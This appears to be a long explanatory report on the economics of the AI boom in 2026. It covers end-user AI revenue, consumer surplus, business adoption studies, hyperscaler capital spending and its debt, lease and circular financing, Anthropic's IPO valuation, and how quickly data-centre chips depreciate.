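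Large established companies spend very little by comparison. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. For a company with $10 billion of quarterly costs, that means less than $10 million. AI has therefore barely changed what these companies spend their money on, though optimists may be right that this leaves room to grow. Kharazian finds that growth outside the top 1% is still fairly slow.

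### Counting each dollar once

Adding up every AI company's sales would count many dollars two or three times. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives an example based on work by Exponential View, Azhar's research firm: a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays a model developer $60, and the developer pays a cloud company $30.

| Company | Sales | Passed on | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
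| Cursor | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | – | $30 |
| Total | $190 | | $100 |

The sales add up to $190, although the customer paid only $100. An analyst can remove the double counting by counting only the final sale or by adding up what each company keeps, and both methods give $100. Exponential View used the second method, which required building accounts for every major company in the chain. Many of those companies are private, so the result depends on estimates of their contracts.

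By this method, end-user revenue for the whole generative AI market was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and totaled $110 billion over the previous twelve months. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary for investment professionals, gives $110 billion as the total for 2025, but the firm's other figures fit the twelve months to June 2026 better. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* puts customer spending at $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and CFA UK gives quarterly growth of about 35%. Together, these imply about $60 billion for 2025 and $109 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. This match shows only that the estimate is internally consistent, because all the numbers have the same source.

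The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so $175 billion is roughly 0.15% of it, which You and Bye round to about one-thousandth. This is only a comparison of scale, because much of what firms pay for AI is a cost of making other things and does not count as final output in gross domestic product.

Other totals for "the AI market" are much larger or smaller. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, collects several for 2025: $37 billion from Menlo Ventures, $307 billion from IDC and $1.478 trillion from Gartner. Dubach explains that each is correct for what it covers. Menlo counted only American companies' spending on generative AI, while Gartner's total also covers hardware such as servers, chips and phones. Gartner's figure is of little use for judging what end users pay because it includes the infrastructure that their payments are supposed to fund.

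### What revenue leaves out

Economists call the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price consumer surplus:

consumer surplus = highest price the buyer would pay − price paid

A translator might be willing to pay up to $90 a month for a chatbot that costs $20. The developer records $20 in revenue, and the translator gains a surplus of $70. If competition pushes the price down to $10 and the chatbot stays just as useful, revenue halves but the surplus rises to $80. If the same chatbot becomes free, the developer earns nothing from the translator, and the surplus is the full $90.

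The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this surplus in an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article. They asked a representative sample of American adults to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. Users wanted an average of about $98 to give it up. Multiplying by twelve months and about 82 million users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. The pseudonymous blogger stevenc81 writes in *What AI is actually worth* that the four main American suppliers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, but considers that figure too narrow.

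A later version of the estimate gives $172 billion a year, but it uses the mean, which a few users who value AI very highly can raise a lot. Suppose nine people want $10 to go without AI for a month and one wants $900. The mean is $99, but the median, or middle answer, is $10. stevenc81 calculates that using the median would cut the total to $16 billion, and after several corrections estimates about $25 billion, with a range from $5 billion to $60 billion.

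The median isn't the right basis for a total, though. If the tenth person really does value AI at $900 a month, that value belongs in the sum. The better objection is that researchers can't easily tell a programmer who depends on AI from someone who clicks through the survey carelessly. People also tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. For both reasons, the true figure is probably below $172 billion, but even $25 billion is a large benefit. No company collects that benefit as revenue, so it can't pay for data centres.

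Falling prices have widened this gap for businesses too. Ramp's clients paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a drop of 41%. The price then fell by another 21% in a month, according to Kharazian. Part of the decline comes from buyers switching to cheaper models, which Ramp says some companies have made the default for all staff. But developers have also made their best models cheaper to use. A task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5, according to SaaStr.

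CFA UK reports that Exponential View found a 10% price drop raises AI usage by 12–18%. At the lower price, that increases developers' revenue by only about 1–6% (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.062), so revenue is a poor measure of how much more AI people are using.

Nolan reported that Anthropic lost roughly $600 million to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, money that its customers kept. Customers gained a dollar of surplus for every dollar Anthropic lost on use they would have bought anyway, and less on use they bought only because the price fell.

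### When revenue overstates value

Buyers sometimes pay for AI that does not help them. In spring 2026 some technology companies went through a "token-maxing" phase, pushing staff to use as much AI as possible. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) describes companies surprised by their bills after enterprise customers moved to full metered prices. By June, some customers had begun to resist the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

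The heaviest AI users, Ramp's top 1%, spent less in August, but their spending reached a new high by October. If most of the spending had been experimental, they should have cut back sharply once they saw the bills. The rebound suggests that most of them found the tools worth paying for, or at least did not want to fall behind competitors who had them.

Revenue can also exceed the value a sale creates when a developer sells below cost. If a customer pays $50 for a service that costs $80 to provide and values it at only $55, the sale adds $50 to revenue but destroys $25 of value. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) claims that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost, which Meta can afford because advertising covers its expenses. Anthropic's prices overall comfortably cover the cost of running its models, though they may not always cover research as well.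 Serving customers took less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which was less than a fifth of its revenue. A few very heavy users on flat-rate plans may still cost more to serve than they pay.

Models with cheaper tokens can cost buyers more per completed task. PitchBook calculates that a model with a higher token price finishes a typical business task for about $2.56, while the cheapest model costs $5.83 because it fails more often. Buyers who keep paying for expensive models may therefore be saving money, which is a reason to take their spending seriously as a sign of value.

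The hardest distortion to measure is substitution, as when the law firm cancels an older database to pay for its AI tool. The firm probably prefers the new tool, but the gain is only the difference in value between the two. The analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, puts spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. End-user AI revenue could grow more than eightfold from June's level just by taking that money from other suppliers. AI revenue can therefore grow rapidly while what the economy produces changes only modestly, at least until that revenue is much larger than it is now.

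### Do business buyers gain, and do they come back?

The most reliable evidence of gains comes from particular jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The models were much weaker than today's, but the study covers a single company and a job that suits AI well, so the 15% can't be applied to a whole firm.

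Executives report much smaller gains at company level. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The two findings are compatible because a firm that spends $16 per employee a month has not bought enough AI for the effect to show in its accounts. The survey was also too early to capture most of 2026's growth in coding agents.

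Counts of AI users are weak evidence of financial returns. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in mid-2026 said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns that reported use, observed payment and financial return are separate. Payment figures can also mislead. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the figure is Ramp's 55.9%, which covers only Ramp's clients.

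*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) matched AI spending to workforce records at more than 21,000 American firms, in work by Ramp's economists and the data company Revelio Labs. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. This is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because a start-up that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy AI at the same time. The result still counts against the idea that heavy spenders are mainly using AI to replace their staff.

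*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, a much gloomier figure that newspapers and investors widely repeated. The figure mostly describes custom or task-specific AI tools, which about 60% of the organisations had looked into, 20% had piloted, and 5% had put into regular use with a marked effect. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software.

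The claim also leaves out the most common way of using AI. About 40% of organisations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT, and employees at more than 90% of companies used personal AI accounts for work. The study drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses collected at conferences, and a review of about 300 public projects. It judged success by what users or executives said rather than by audited savings. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, the kind of product the study recommended. The study is reasonable evidence that many custom projects stalled in early 2025, but not that 95% of spending on AI was wasted.

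Customers' later spending is a better test of whether they are satisfied. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%. For most software companies, 120% would be good. Customers would be unlikely to increase their spending ninefold if they saw no benefit. Quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the year, so if the retention figure covers all customers and is based on quarterly revenue, customers from a year earlier supplied roughly three-quarters of third-quarter sales.

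But a few enthusiastic customers can produce such a figure on their own. If ten customers pay $1 each, nine leave and the last raises its spending to $90, retention is also 900%. The measure shows that customers as a group spend far more, but not how many of them quit. Customers also don't stay with the same product for long. According to Azhar, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, so its customers decide about twice a year whether to pay for a new model, while rivals are also releasing theirs.

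## How much is being spent on AI infrastructure, and who finances it?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, about 75% more than in 2025 and nearly five times as much as in 2023. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) adds up the companies' forecasts as of their third-quarter results: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta.

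*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the January forecasts for the same four companies at a little over $640 billion. The top of the range fell by $5 billion in October because Microsoft lowered its estimate. Microsoft did so because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it had decided to build less.

Meta and Alphabet may still fall short of their full-year spending forecasts. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $34.9 billion in the third. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third.

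The table compares the four companies' spending with wider counts. The 2023 figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) on Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the blog's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Voronoi adds Oracle to make five. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), from the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, forecasts spending for six companies by also including SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies: the first five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

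| Year | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Wider counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | $162 billion (five companies) |
| 2023 | $155 billion | – |
| 2024 | $251 billion | – |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $448 billion (five companies) |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion expected | $957 billion expected (nine companies) |
| 2027 | – | above $1.3 trillion (six) or $1.5 trillion (nine) |

Spending fell slightly, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The four companies then increased their spending by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate of 72% a year to five companies' spending from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, so the 2026 plans roughly continue the trend.

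Vanguard's series, which uses analysts' consensus forecasts, puts spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and keeps it almost flat until 2030. The flat part deserves little trust because recent forecasts have been much too low. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the five largest American cloud companies to reach $1 trillion in 2029, according to Fi-Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). By August, it expected six companies to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027. SpaceX, the added company, would have to spend $300 billion that year to account for the extra spending. Amazon and Alphabet have given no figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly".

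### Why the totals differ

The choice of companies explains only part of the gap between $957 billion and $720–740 billion. If the four largest spend what they forecast, the other five in TrendForce's count must spend about $227 billion in 2026. TrendForce's growth rate of 106% implies that all nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, with only about $49 billion of that coming from those five. Their spending would have to more than quadruple in a year. It seems more likely that TrendForce counts some spending by the four largest that they leave out of their own forecasts.

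Companies also define capex differently, especially when they lease equipment. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment in instalments over most of its useful life and treats it as its own. Suppose Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each take a $100 server on a five-year finance lease. Under the definitions Epoch AI lists, Microsoft's reported capex rises by $100 immediately. Meta's rises by roughly $20 a year as it repays the principal. Alphabet's does not rise, because Alphabet reports only cash purchases.

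The companies' own statements match this. Meta (2026) forecasts capital expenditures "including principal payments on finance leases", while Amazon's $220 billion is for "cash CapEx". The $720–740 billion total therefore combines figures that measure different things. The differences matter because finance leases can be large. They made up about a quarter of Microsoft's 2025 capex, or $29 billion. None of these totals include ordinary rentals, which accountants call operating leases, so the totals understate how much capacity the companies are acquiring.

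The companies' totals also include spending unrelated to AI, which makes them overstate AI investment. Almost $40 billion of the $134.7 billion Amazon spent in 2025 went outside its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), including on warehouses and satellites. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion. Alphabet's spending is harder to divide because Search, YouTube, its cloud customers and its AI models all need data centres. Epoch AI notes that the companies do not publish the exact portion that goes to AI. A crude estimate treats 2023 as a normal year and counts everything above that level, which gives about $575 billion of extra spending in 2026, most of it probably for AI.

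### Spending more than the business brings in

Until recently the largest hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their own income. The usual measure is free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and its capex:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capex

In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta generated about $580 billion in operating cash flow and spent $416 billion on capex. Their planned capex for 2026 is well above their 2025 operating cash flow. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

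Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in a quarter when its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026). Profit can exceed free cash flow because Alphabet pays for a server at once but depreciates it over about six years. Its capex that quarter was 121% of its cash from operations. A European Union fine of $5.2 billion and a build-up of AI chips for sale to customers also reduced its cash flow. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of stock. That is more than four times the shortfall, so it was probably also raising money for later.

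S&P expects all six companies in its August 2026 report to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's latest quarter doesn't fit this forecast well, although late deliveries made its spending unusually low. The 2029 recovery largely reflects S&P's general modeling assumption that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028.

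Negative free cash flow is normal for a company that builds capacity before selling it, and it doesn't mean the investment has failed. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities. But the boom now depends on outsiders who can refuse to fund it. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and it is creating a new class of shares that it could sell to raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

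### Bonds, private loans and leases

American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. How much more each company can borrow depends on its credit rating. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July. Another cut would turn about $117 billion of Oracle's bonds into "junk", which many funds are not allowed to hold. According to 鲍 in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, Amazon's AA rating could come under pressure around 2027 unless its profits rise or its spending slows, while Alphabet has much more room to borrow.

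Smaller data-centre companies usually borrow against a particular building. S&P Global says that banks and other lenders typically finance construction. Once tenants are paying rent, the owner can sell securities that entitle investors to part of that rent. Operators raised about $50 billion this way between 2021 and September 2025.

Investment funds also lend directly to such projects, which is known as private credit. These loans don't trade on public markets, so outsiders learn less about them. Mark Habib of S&P said in October 2026 that hyperscalers certainly had more AI-related debt than his agency could see, partly because it may never hear of deals it does not rate (财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026)). He did not estimate the amount and saw no reason yet to change the ratings.

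Some of this debt belongs to special-purpose companies, each of which owns a single project. Meta uses one for Hyperion, its data-centre site in Louisiana. Platformonomics describes the arrangement, which had a budget of $27 billion at the time. Meta contributed assets and owns 20% of the project, and outside investors own the rest. Meta has agreed to lease the data centres and has guaranteed the investors' returns if it does not renew. Meta keeps the project off its balance sheet because it holds that it doesn't control the special-purpose company, although Platformonomics reports that Meta's auditor did not entirely agree.

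This project and a similar one in Texas are now expected to cost a combined $41 billion, of which outsiders will supply about $33 billion. Meta's capex excludes that $33 billion, even though the sites are being built for Meta. Meta will record its lease payments, which begin in 2028 and 2029, as operating costs.

The guarantee matters as much as the lease. Suppose investors build a data centre for $100, and the tenant guarantees that it will still be worth $60 when a four-year lease ends. If the tenant leaves and the building sells for $40, the tenant owes the investors $20. It therefore carries much of the risk without having taken on the debt. How much of that $20 it records in its accounts beforehand depends on how likely it thinks the payment is. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) makes the same objection to lease figures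 in general, because they follow accounting rules that "require significant judgment about the future".

Moody's warned that companies using leases to move data-centre liabilities off their balance sheets risk a "material" decline in credit quality. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) puts the liabilities in the hundreds of billions of dollars and says that S&P took a different view. Moody's has the stronger case, at least where the tenant gives a guarantee, because the tenant will owe money under it just when demand for data centres is weak.

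### Circular financing, step by step

Suppose OpenAI spends all of Nvidia's $30 billion investment on Nvidia's chips, and those chips cost Nvidia $10 billion to make. Both assumptions are simplifications, and in practice a cloud company often buys the chips and rents them to the AI developer.

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion and receives shares in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI pays the $30 billion back to Nvidia and receives chips.
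3. Nvidia reports $30 billion of revenue and, after the cost of the chips, $20 billion of profit.

Nvidia now has $10 billion less cash than before and $30 billion of OpenAI shares. The shares are a good investment if OpenAI prospers, but if it fails, Nvidia must write off the $30 billion, which cancels the $20 billion of profit and leaves Nvidia $10 billion poorer.

Whether the deal inflates demand depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If other investors would have provided the money on similar terms, OpenAI would have bought the same chips anyway, and the deal only moves risk from those investors to Nvidia's shareholders. If nobody else would have provided the money, the $30 billion of sales exists only because Nvidia funded it. In that case, an analyst who projects future chip demand from those sales will overestimate it, unless OpenAI eventually earns enough from its customers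 to keep buying chips with its own money.

Nvidia's accounts cannot show which case applies, but prices give some evidence. Developers that held chips only because suppliers paid for them would have little reason to rent more at a premium, yet Anthropic paid a premium on $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests real scarcity in 2026, but it does not show how strong demand will be in 2030, when much of the capacity under construction will be running.

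S&P applies the term circular financing more widely, to guarantees, loans for buying chips and take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. In its outlook, which 鲍 summarises, S&P warns that such links can amplify a fall in demand. An AI developer that cannot pay its cloud bill reduces the cloud company's income. If the cloud company then abandons a lease, it must honour its guarantee to the building's investors while other tenants are leaving. Each company may be able to meet its own commitments, but many companies' commitments would come due at the same time.

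### Anthropic's commitments and its share sale

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that payments on Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments extend over about two decades, with about $121.3 billion due to Google's cloud. Spread evenly over twenty years, the total would be about $45 billion a year, compared with third-quarter sales at an annual rate of $68 billion. The commitments are therefore more manageable than the total suggests, though the company has other costs and some of the contracts are probably much shorter than twenty years.

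These commitments can't be added to hyperscalers' capex without counting some spending twice. When Google buys servers to fulfil Anthropic's contract, the servers count towards both Anthropic's commitments and Google's capex. Before Google buys them, they may also be included in Alphabet's $924 billion of committed future purchases. On the sales side, Microsoft has yet to fulfil $677 billion of contracts with business customers, 73% more than a year before. Such contracts reassure lenders, but whether AI developers can pay for theirs depends on their future sales.

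Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Anthropic sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed just over $97 on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), even though the main American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI. The $81 billion would cover about 9% of Anthropic's commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or later share sales.

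The price shows roughly what investors need Anthropic to become. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year, receive no dividends and hold for ten years:

value needed in 2036 = $1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $3.9 trillion

If the market then values Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit must be about $156 billion. If Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs about $520 billion in revenue a year. All three assumptions are debatable, and a 15% margin would double the required revenue. Revenue would have to grow about 23% a year for a decade to rise from $68 billion to $520 billion. Anthropic would then be enormous, but it could reach that size without AI automating most office work, so the valuation is compatible with the view that AI's effects will be slower.

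A share price is also an average over very different possible futures. If Anthropic had a one-in-ten chance of being worth $15 trillion today and was otherwise worthless, a buyer who cared only about the average would also value it at $1.5 trillion. The price therefore doesn't show whether buyers widely expect steady growth or see a small chance of transformation. Anthropic also sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for all the shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

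### Why a company may overbuild on purpose

A company can have good reason to overbuild even without the rivalry in Goswami's prisoner's dilemma, because it must order data centres before it knows how many it will need. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order the day's copies in advance. The best order covers demand in this share of cases:

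share of cases covered = cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

Suppose a company might need any number of data centres from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Each unused one loses it $1 billion, and each missing one costs it $4 billion in lost business. To minimise its average loss, it should build enough to meet demand in 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of cases. That means building 80, although it expects to need only 50. On average 32 of the 80 will be idle, but the company's average loss will be $40 billion, compared with $62.5 billion if it had built 50. An outsider who inferred demand for 80 data centres from the construction would overestimate it by 30 on average.

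Executives describe falling behind as the greater danger. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the capital spending over 25 years would be more convenient but was not possible. He also said that AWS customers who spend more on AI buy more of its ordinary computing and storage. If he is right, a shortage of AI capacity that sends customers to a rival may cost Amazon their other business as well as the AI sales.

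Alphabet has a more defensive reason to spend. Platformonomics argues that chatbots could displace Google's search business, perhaps the most profitable in history. A company protecting an income of $100 billion a year could sensibly spend a great deal on AI even if it expected no extra income. Its shareholders would be better off than if it had lost the business, but the spending would not show that AI had added $100 billion to the economy.

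The argument for overbuilding treats the cost of a surplus as fixed, but if every hyperscaler overbuilds, they will all have idle data centres at the same time and rents will fall. It also assumes that the company can survive a bad result, which is a safer assumption for Alphabet than for Oracle. Shareholders may not accept the reasoning either. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its third-quarter results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although 王 also lists weak advertising sales and lower profit among the disappointments.

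Strong cloud sales give the companies some evidence of demand. In the third quarter AWS's revenue grew 39% from a year before, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%, though part of Google's growth came from selling chips. Some of the cloud companies' customers are AI developers spending investors' money, so this revenue doesn't directly measure what end users pay. The hyperscalers could provide better evidence by publishing what their AI investments earn, but S&P found that none of the six had done so. S&P therefore assumes in its ratings that the companies know what they are doing and that the investments will eventually pay off.

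## Can revenue catch up with the spending?

Because the hyperscalers do not publish what their AI investments earn, outsiders have to estimate how much revenue would justify the spending. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how long a data centre earns money and how fast revenue will grow in that time.

### Cahn's sum and Azhar's ratio

The investor David Cahn starts from the sales of Nvidia. In June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, Cahn took Nvidia's expected sales, then about $150 billion a year, and doubled them twice:

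revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly sales × 2 × 2

The first doubling covers the full cost of data centres, since chips account for about half of it and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. The second gives the companies that rent the chips a gross margin of 50%, so a start-up paying $1 for computing sells its product for $2. The result was $600 billion. Cahn credited the industry with roughly $100 billion of yearly AI revenue, on assumptions he called generous, and called the missing $500 billion a hole.

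*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts the same sum at $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. The latest figure uses a forecast of Nvidia's sales at the end of 2026. Using the $75.2 billion that Nvidia had already sold in one quarter instead gives $1.2 trillion. Cahn also reaches $1.5 trillion by doubling the hyperscalers' expected capex of about $750 billion. He expects the Nvidia-based formula to give too low a figure in future, because memory prices are rising and it leaves out data centres that use other companies' chips.

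Azhar instead divides the industry's yearly investment by its yearly revenue. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* that revenue covered about one-sixth of investment in November 2025. Azhar has since said that the ratio fell from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months, and regards 3 as the level at which revenue firmly supports investment.

As a rough update, the four largest hyperscalers' planned 2026 capex of about $730 billion is 4.2 times June's annualized end-user revenue of $175 billion. If end-user revenue kept growing by 35% a quarter until December, it would total about $200 billion for 2026 and the ratio would be 3.7, though the developers' slowdown in the autumn makes this optimistic. The same method gives a ratio of about 6.9 for 2025.

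Other commentators think the gap is getting worse. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, argue that it has widened so much that the revenue needed to close it looks implausibly large. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that spending is far outpacing income. They are right that the gap is growing in dollars. Capex exceeded end-user revenue by about $356 billion in 2025 and will exceed it by about $530 billion in 2026, even on the optimistic revenue figure. But revenue has grown faster than capex in percentage terms, so the ratio of capex to revenue has fallen.

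### Spreading the cost over several years

A data centre that opens in 2026 will still earn money in 2030, so it doesn't have to pay for itself in its first year. Cahn now says explicitly that the $1.5 trillion is the revenue one year's capex needs over its whole life. The $500 billion hole of 2024 was misleading because it subtracted one year's revenue from a sum that customers could pay over several years.

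An illustration shows how much difference this makes. Take $740 billion, the top of the four companies' forecasts for 2026, and assume that 60% of it buys equipment that lasts five years and 40% pays for buildings that last twenty. The owners want a return of 10% a year. In the first year they need:

- $444 billion ÷ 5 = $88.8 billion for wear on the equipment
- $296 billion ÷ 20 = $14.8 billion for wear on the buildings
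- 10% of $740 billion = $74 billion for the return

The total is about $178 billion, before electricity, staff and other running costs. If the equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to about $237 billion.

The requirement falls after the first year, because the owners have recovered part of their money and need a return only on the rest. Equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage, would be lower than the first-year figure:

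| Life of equipment | Needed in the first year | Equal yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $178 billion | $152 billion |
| Three years | $237 billion | $213 billion |

The 60–40 split and the 10% return are assumptions, and some of the $740 billion has nothing to do with AI. But the table shows why a ratio of four or even six does not by itself mean that the investors will lose money.

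The payments grow, however, because each year's data centres add to those of earlier years. The four companies' capex above its 2023 level, a crude measure of AI spending, will total about $930 billion from 2024 to 2026. At five-year lives, that requires about $190 billion a year, close to June's end-user revenue. At three-year lives, it requires about $270 billion. Neither figure includes running costs or other companies' data centres, so revenue is not yet enough, though much of the new equipment is not yet in use.

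Cahn's method sets a higher target because it includes everyone's running costs and profit. He estimates that all the data centres built since ChatGPT's launch need to bring in about $3 trillion in revenue over their lives. Spread over five years, that is $600 billion a year, or 3.4 times June's end-user revenue. If end-user revenue doubled or tripled each year, roughly the pace at which OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing in late autumn, it would reach $600 billion a year in one to two years.

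The revenue needed will rise in the meantime. If hyperscaler capex reaches the $1.1 trillion that analysts forecast for 2027 and stays there until 2030, covering the cost of the equipment and buildings bought from 2026 to 2030 will take about $1.05 trillion of revenue a year before running costs, on the five-year assumption. That is nearly as much as the yearly capex. Azhar's threshold of 3 may suit a period when spending is growing fast, but it would be far too lenient once spending levels off.

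### How long do the chips last?

In the illustration, the choice between a three-year and a five-year useful life changes annual depreciation by about $60 billion. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of choosing useful lives that are too long. According to Nolan, he alleged that this would inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and overstate Oracle's by as much as 27% and Meta's by as much as 21%.

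If a company buys a $100 server and expects to use it for six years, it charges $16.67 a year against profit. If the server turns out to be worthless after three years, the right charge would have been $33.33 a year. The server is still on the books at $50, and the company has to write off that $50 at once. The server costs $100 in cash either way, but reported profits are too high for three years and then drop when the company takes the write-off.

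Burry's total averages about $59 billion a year. In the illustration, 2026's equipment alone would add that much to yearly depreciation if it lasted three years instead of five. A total that size is therefore plausible, and the disagreement is about how quickly chips lose their value.

A chip that still works can lose much of its value when a newer one does the same job for less money. Cahn made this argument in 2024 about the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Its successor, the B100, was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing. Companies renting out H100s would eventually have to halve their prices to compete. Cahn expected H100s to be worth much less after three or four years than their buyers had assumed.

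The argument for longer chip lives is that an old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of its electricity and upkeep, even if newer chips are better. Its owner can move it from training new models to simpler work, and when computing is scarce, customers will rent almost any working chip.

Rental prices are the best test, and so far they support the longer chip lifespans. Raghu Raghuram, an adviser to the venture-capital firm a16z, says that prices for GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, had always gone down but have now fallen and risen again (董, *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*). The firm had just launched a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, so it has an interest in making this claim. But Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term compute is consistent with his claim.

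High rents during a shortage don't show how long the chips will keep earning money. The a16z investors themselves expect supply to take three to five years to catch up with demand, and old chips will be harder to rent at high prices when it does. Most of the equipment from this boom is less than three years old, so nobody has yet seen how much it earns in its fourth and fifth years.

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, thinks most existing data centres will be obsolete once the next generation of computing arrives. A rack of servers that used to draw 5–10 kilowatts will draw 100–150, which requires liquid cooling and stronger floors. If the buildings last ten years instead of twenty, the equal yearly payments in the illustration rise from $152 billion to $165 billion, a much smaller increase than shorter chip lives would cause.

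### What developers earn and lose

Data-centre owners can recover their money only if their tenants can pay the rent, and the largest AI tenants do not reliably make a profit. Anthropic had an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of revenue, but an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue.

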